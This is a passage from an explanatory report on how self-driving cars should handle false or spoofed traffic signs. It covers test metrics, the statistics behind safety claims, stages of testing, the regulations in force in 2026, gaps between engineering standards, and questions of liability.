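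### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Missed false signs | Share of false signs that the car trusted | Cars rarely meet one, and nobody notices when they do |
| Genuine signs disregarded | Number per 100,000 genuine signs | Someone has to find out which signs were genuine |
| Needless detours and stops | Number per 1,000 trips | Someone has to confirm that the road was open |
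| Added time and distance | The average and the worst 1% of trips, including delay to others | Needs an estimate of the trip without the detour |
| Crashes per detour | Compared with the planned road | Too rare to measure before large-scale service |
| Load on remote staff | Requests per hour and waiting time in the busiest hour | A normal day reveals little about a blackout |

A fleet's own records will hardly ever show that its cars obeyed a false sign. If one sign in 10,000 is spoofed, as in the earlier illustration, staff who checked 10,000 signs at random would find about one. Testers therefore have to measure the miss rate with their own fake signs.

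A genuine sign that the car never detected should also count as disregarded, because the car drives past it either way. The company should report these cases separately, since a log of the car's decisions will not contain them. In Phoenix, for example, Waymo's cars made no decision about the ramp closure signs because they did not recognise them.

Crashes per detour take the longest to measure. If a car crashes once every 800,000 km and each detour adds 2 km, there will be about one extra crash per 400,000 detours. A company would need about 1.2 million detours without a crash to show that its rate is no higher than that (the calculation is explained below). Until then, testers have to rely on more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses.

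### Why recognition accuracy is not enough

Suppose two cars each pass a million signs. Car A reads 99.9% of them correctly and has no checks to catch errors, so it acts on all 1,000 misreadings. Car B reads only 99% correctly, but its checks flag 95% of the 10,000 misreadings, so it acts on 500, half as many as Car A.

Car B's checks also flag 1% of the signs it read correctly, about 9,900. If it slows down for a second at each one, it is clearly the better car. If it takes a 4-minute detour each time, it loses 660 hours to avoid 500 mistakes, or about 79 minutes per mistake, a delay that recognition accuracy doesn't measure.

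Zhang and colleagues note that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the whole system. The car can also do the wrong thing when a component works. In the Belgian test, Tesla's software recognised the 30 km/h signs, but the car often drove faster anyway.

### From recorded drives to public roads

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the new UN rules as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has presented a similar method for checking whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 criteria. It makes sense to start testing a fallback system with replayed drives, because they endanger nobody.

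In a replay, testers run the new software on recordings from past trips. A large fleet can supply millions of signs with real mud, rust and low sun, so replay is the best early way to measure the false alarm rate and find wrongly dismissed signs. But the recorded car does not respond to the new software. If the software brakes 40 metres before a sign, the recording continues at the old speed, so testers cannot tell whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. The recordings also contain few or no spoofed signs.

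In a simulator, the car's actions change what happens next. Testers can try a fake no-entry sign in a thousand traffic patterns, close two roads at once, or make the simulated remote staff take ten minutes to answer. They can also test a false speed limit at motorway speed without risk. However, a simulated sticker may affect the software differently from a printed one in the rain. The European Commission therefore requires manufacturers to assess the credibility of their simulation tools and include the assessment when they apply for approval. One useful check is to repeat some simulated runs on a track and compare where the car stops.

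Tests on a closed track use a real camera, real brakes and printed signs, and testers can safely tamper with the signs. They should drive at road speeds rather than the 5 mph Wang and colleagues used in their car park tests. The main limit is how many runs testers have time for. At five minutes each, 300 runs take 25 hours, so 300 runs for each of 20 combinations of sign and attack would take 500 hours. The tests also include no surprises, because the test team sets up everything on the track.

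On public roads with a trained driver on board, the car meets roadworks that nobody planned for it and uses its real route planner and remote staff. The driver will often take over before the car's own response is clear, so testers have to reconstruct the rest in simulation. They cannot put up fake signs, because other road users would see them, but they could insert a false sign into the software's list of detected signs and watch whether the car finds a sensible detour. This tests the car's response but skips sign detection.

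Only monitoring after launch covers enough trips to measure crashes per detour or the load on remote staff on a bad day. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But passengers and other road users bear the risk during this stage, so the company should decide in advance which results will make it restrict the service. Without such a rule, managers must decide while they are losing money, as Waymo's managers did with its freeway closures.

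### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the car wrongly dismisses a genuine sign with probability *p*, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of *n* encounters without a wrong dismissal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters would be less than 1 in 20. To show that the car wrongly dismisses fewer than 1 sign in 100,000, testers therefore need about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Each failure raises the number of encounters needed.

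| Wrong dismissals in the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

A car that only just meets the target, with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 5% chance of getting through the test's 300,000 encounters without a mistake. With a true rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

How "encounter" is defined matters as much as the number. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week and passes 20 signs per trip would reach 300,000 in about five hours. But nearly all of these signs are clean and match the map, so nothing would lead the car to dismiss them. In the earlier illustration, only 291 signs in a million were both flagged by the detector and contradicted by the map. The same fleet would need about two years to pass 300,000 of those. Counting only these signs is much more informative, because they are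 the ones a car is most likely to dismiss.

Repeated encounters also provide less evidence than new ones. A fleet that passes 3,000 signs 100 times each has 300,000 encounters, but if mistakes depend mainly on the individual sign, the evidence is closer to that from 3,000 encounters, and the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. A software update weakens the evidence further because the old record is of a different program. Replaying the earlier encounters through the new version recovers some of that evidence.

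The formula is also valid only if future encounters resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for one that doesn't. If a certain sticker makes the car dismiss a stop sign every time, but nobody used that sticker during the test, the car can have a clean record over 300,000 or even 300 million encounters and still fail at the first junction where someone puts it on a sign.

Testing known attacks helps, but the results apply only to those attacks, so each new pattern needs its own test. Three hundred runs without a successful attack show, with 95% confidence, that one pattern works less than 1% of the time under the conditions tested. In the car park tests, a pattern that failed in all three runs could still work up to 63% of the time at the same confidence level.

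A more useful measure is how much effort a successful attack takes. The company could give an independent team a fixed budget, a car and a full description of the defences, then report how long the team took to fool the car and what the car did next. The team needs the description because an attack designed around a detector can defeat it, as happened to PercepGuard. The worst outcome deserves more attention than the average one, because sending the car through a stop sign is a much bigger problem than making it take a 4-minute detour.

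### The rules in October 2026

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force since 2021 | An audited system for managing cyber risks, and monitoring for attacks |
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | In force since 2021 | A Level 3 system that obeys traffic rules and hands over to the driver |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Voted through in June 2026, not yet in force | A safety case, audits, tests and monitoring |
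| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Detection of signs, compliance with traffic rules, a safe stop |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but not fully in force | Safe and legal driving without human monitoring |
| US recall law | In force | A report to NHTSA within five working days of a decision that a safety defect exists, and a free remedy |
| US crash-reporting order | In force since 2021, amended in 2025 | Reports of crashes that involve automated driving |

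The UN regulation on automated driving, which press reports describe as adopted, is not yet in force under the 1958 agreement. On 24 June, countries voted for identical rules under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report. Parties to the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others. The UN objection period for this version ends in late January 2027, and the regulation should take effect then if few enough parties object.

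The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Each country that signed it must bring the rules into its own law or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The June vote alone therefore does not bind an American company.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new rules rely more on a safety case and the manufacturer's safety management than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer can choose how to show that its fallback is safe, and the assessor has to decide whether the argument is good enough. The motoring federation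 FIA calls the rules a beginning, rather than proof that the technology works.

In September, officials were still working on guidance for applying the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A British proposal from April would require strategies for responding to instructions from police and other road safety agents, including instructions to avoid a specific road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that these could come by siren, audio message or written sign. A car would need to distinguish an officer's written sign from a fake one, and the proposal lets manufacturers use remote staff for this.

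In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 remains the main route to approval for fully automated vehicles. It limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted this limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, so it still applies to robotaxi models.

The 2022 regulation requires a vehicle to respond appropriately to traffic signs and roadworks and to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, and these requirements conflict when a sign is doubtful. For a minimal risk manoeuvre, the European Commission asks manufacturers to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 38 metres, including a one-second delay before braking. Harder braking is acceptable after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, but a doubtful sign does not count as such a failure.

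The regulation also requires the vehicle to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, requests to remote staff and minimal risk stops, with the time, position and, where appropriate, the reason. The listed events do not include judging a sign unreliable or changing the route. An investigator could therefore find a record of the stop at the end of a trip but not of the detours before it, unless the company keeps its own log.

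UN Regulation 157 avoids most of these difficulties because it covers Level 3 systems on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and requires an available driver. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car stops itself.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act requires a vehicle to drive "safely" and "legally", and defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is more realistic for sign recognition than requiring perfect compliance, since no camera reads every sign. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

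The United States does not require national approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act when a defect appears. NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have covered Waymo's closed-lane entries, because no crash occurred, and the public learned the details from the recall reports. A fake sign that sends a hundred cars on a needless detour would probably require neither a crash report nor a recall.

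### A false sign falls between the rules

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the European Commission requires automated driving systems to be protected from "unauthorised access" under that regulation. Putting a sticker on a stop sign does not involve accessing the system, so these rules may not cover it. An approval authority could interpret them more broadly, since the regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors, but manufacturers cannot be certain that it will.

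EU rules on speed assistance, published on EUR-Lex, acknowledge that signs may be missing, vandalised or manipulated, and conclude that the driver must always remain responsible. This does not help when a car has no driver. *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis by Gao supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, argues that regulation concentrates on the vehicle and its components and neglects attacks from outside. The thesis predates the UN vote, and the new safety case could fill the gap if assessors ask for evidence on tampered signs.

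ISO 21448, one of the main engineering standards, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that misses a muddy sign. It requires engineers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. It excludes cybersecurity threats.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, rate how serious the damage would be and how feasible each attack is, and then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Because the standard concerns the vehicle's own systems, a company could follow it carefully and still never consider a fake road sign printed on vinyl.

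One team is therefore responsible for mud on a sign, but there may be no team responsible for a sticker that has the same effect. An assessor should ask for a single analysis of wrong signs that covers all causes, since the car often cannot distinguish between the causes.

UL 4600 is the most suitable standard for this because it covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. The company has to state its claims, support them with evidence and get an independent assessment, but the standard sets no pass mark for performance. The company also has to define indicators that show when a claim is no longer true. For example, if the safety case claims fewer than 1 wrong dismissal in 100,000 signs, a third wrong dismissal in the first 100,000 should lead the company to review the safety case. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, was one of the standard's main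 authors.

### May a car disregard a sign it believes is false?

None of these rules settles whether a vehicle may ignore a sign it judges to be fake. The best argument for allowing it is that a fake sign usually has no legal force. In England, a prankster's speed limit sign creates no limit because no traffic regulation order backs it. A careful human driver would also ignore a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, and the new rules use such a driver as their benchmark. EU rules require the system to give the highest priority to protecting human life, and braking to a halt in fast traffic because of an obvious fake would put lives at risk.

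One argument against letting the car ignore a sign it suspects is fake is that it can seldom be sure. In the earlier illustration, a closure sign that had failed two checks was still genuine more than two times out of three. The law also tends to favour obeying the sign. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that many US states have drawn on, presumes that a properly placed sign is official unless competent evidence shows otherwise. Traffic offences often don't depend on what the driver believed, so an honest mistake may be no defence. A fleet running the same software may also repeat a mistake at every similar sign in the country, whereas a human driver would make it once.

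A car that suspects a sign is fake can obey it anyway in most cases. It breaks no law by staying out of a street that is actually open, or by stopping at a junction where no stop is required. But obeying some fake signs is dangerous, such as a 30 km/h limit on a motorway or an arrow that points into oncoming traffic. In these cases, I think the car should be allowed to disregard the sign if independent evidence contradicts it and the alternative is clearly safer. A general permission to ignore signs that the software considers fake would go too far, because there is little evidence that the detectors are reliable.

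### Who answers for a mistake

If a human is supervising, the fallback is usually the driver. The international rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, allow for systems that may be unable to comply with every country's traffic rules, and rely on the driver's involvement to make up for it.

When a car has no driver, the manufacturer or the company that runs the service is the obvious party to hold liable for a crash. It chose the threshold for distrusting a sign, it holds the data, and it can correct every car at once. It could argue that the person who tampered with the sign caused the crash, and that no company can foresee every trick. That argument has weakened since researchers began publishing attacks on traffic signs in 2017, because a manufacturer can hardly call a sticker on a stop sign unforeseeable. A town that left a sign hidden behind a hedge for two years might share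 the liability.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. If a defective product and a third party's act, such as spoofing a sign, together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover money from the third party. The victim still has to establish that the product was defective, so a court might ask whether a reasonably safe car would have detected that the sign was spoofed.

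Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victim when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drove, and regulators can fine the company behind the system or suspend its authorisation.

Remote staff make it harder to assign responsibility. In the Austin school bus case, a remote worker gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. Under EU rules, the automated system continues to perform the driving task even when a remote operator intervenes, which suggests that the system's manufacturer is responsible. A court could still find that the operator's employer trained its staff badly or gave them too little time.

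Much will depend on what the company can show about the moment the car passed the sign. A useful record would include the camera images, the detector's score, the map entry, any answer from remote staff and the options the planner rejected. The recorder the EU requires overwrites its oldest data when full, so a company defending its decision, or an investigator challenging it, has to secure the evidence soon after the event.
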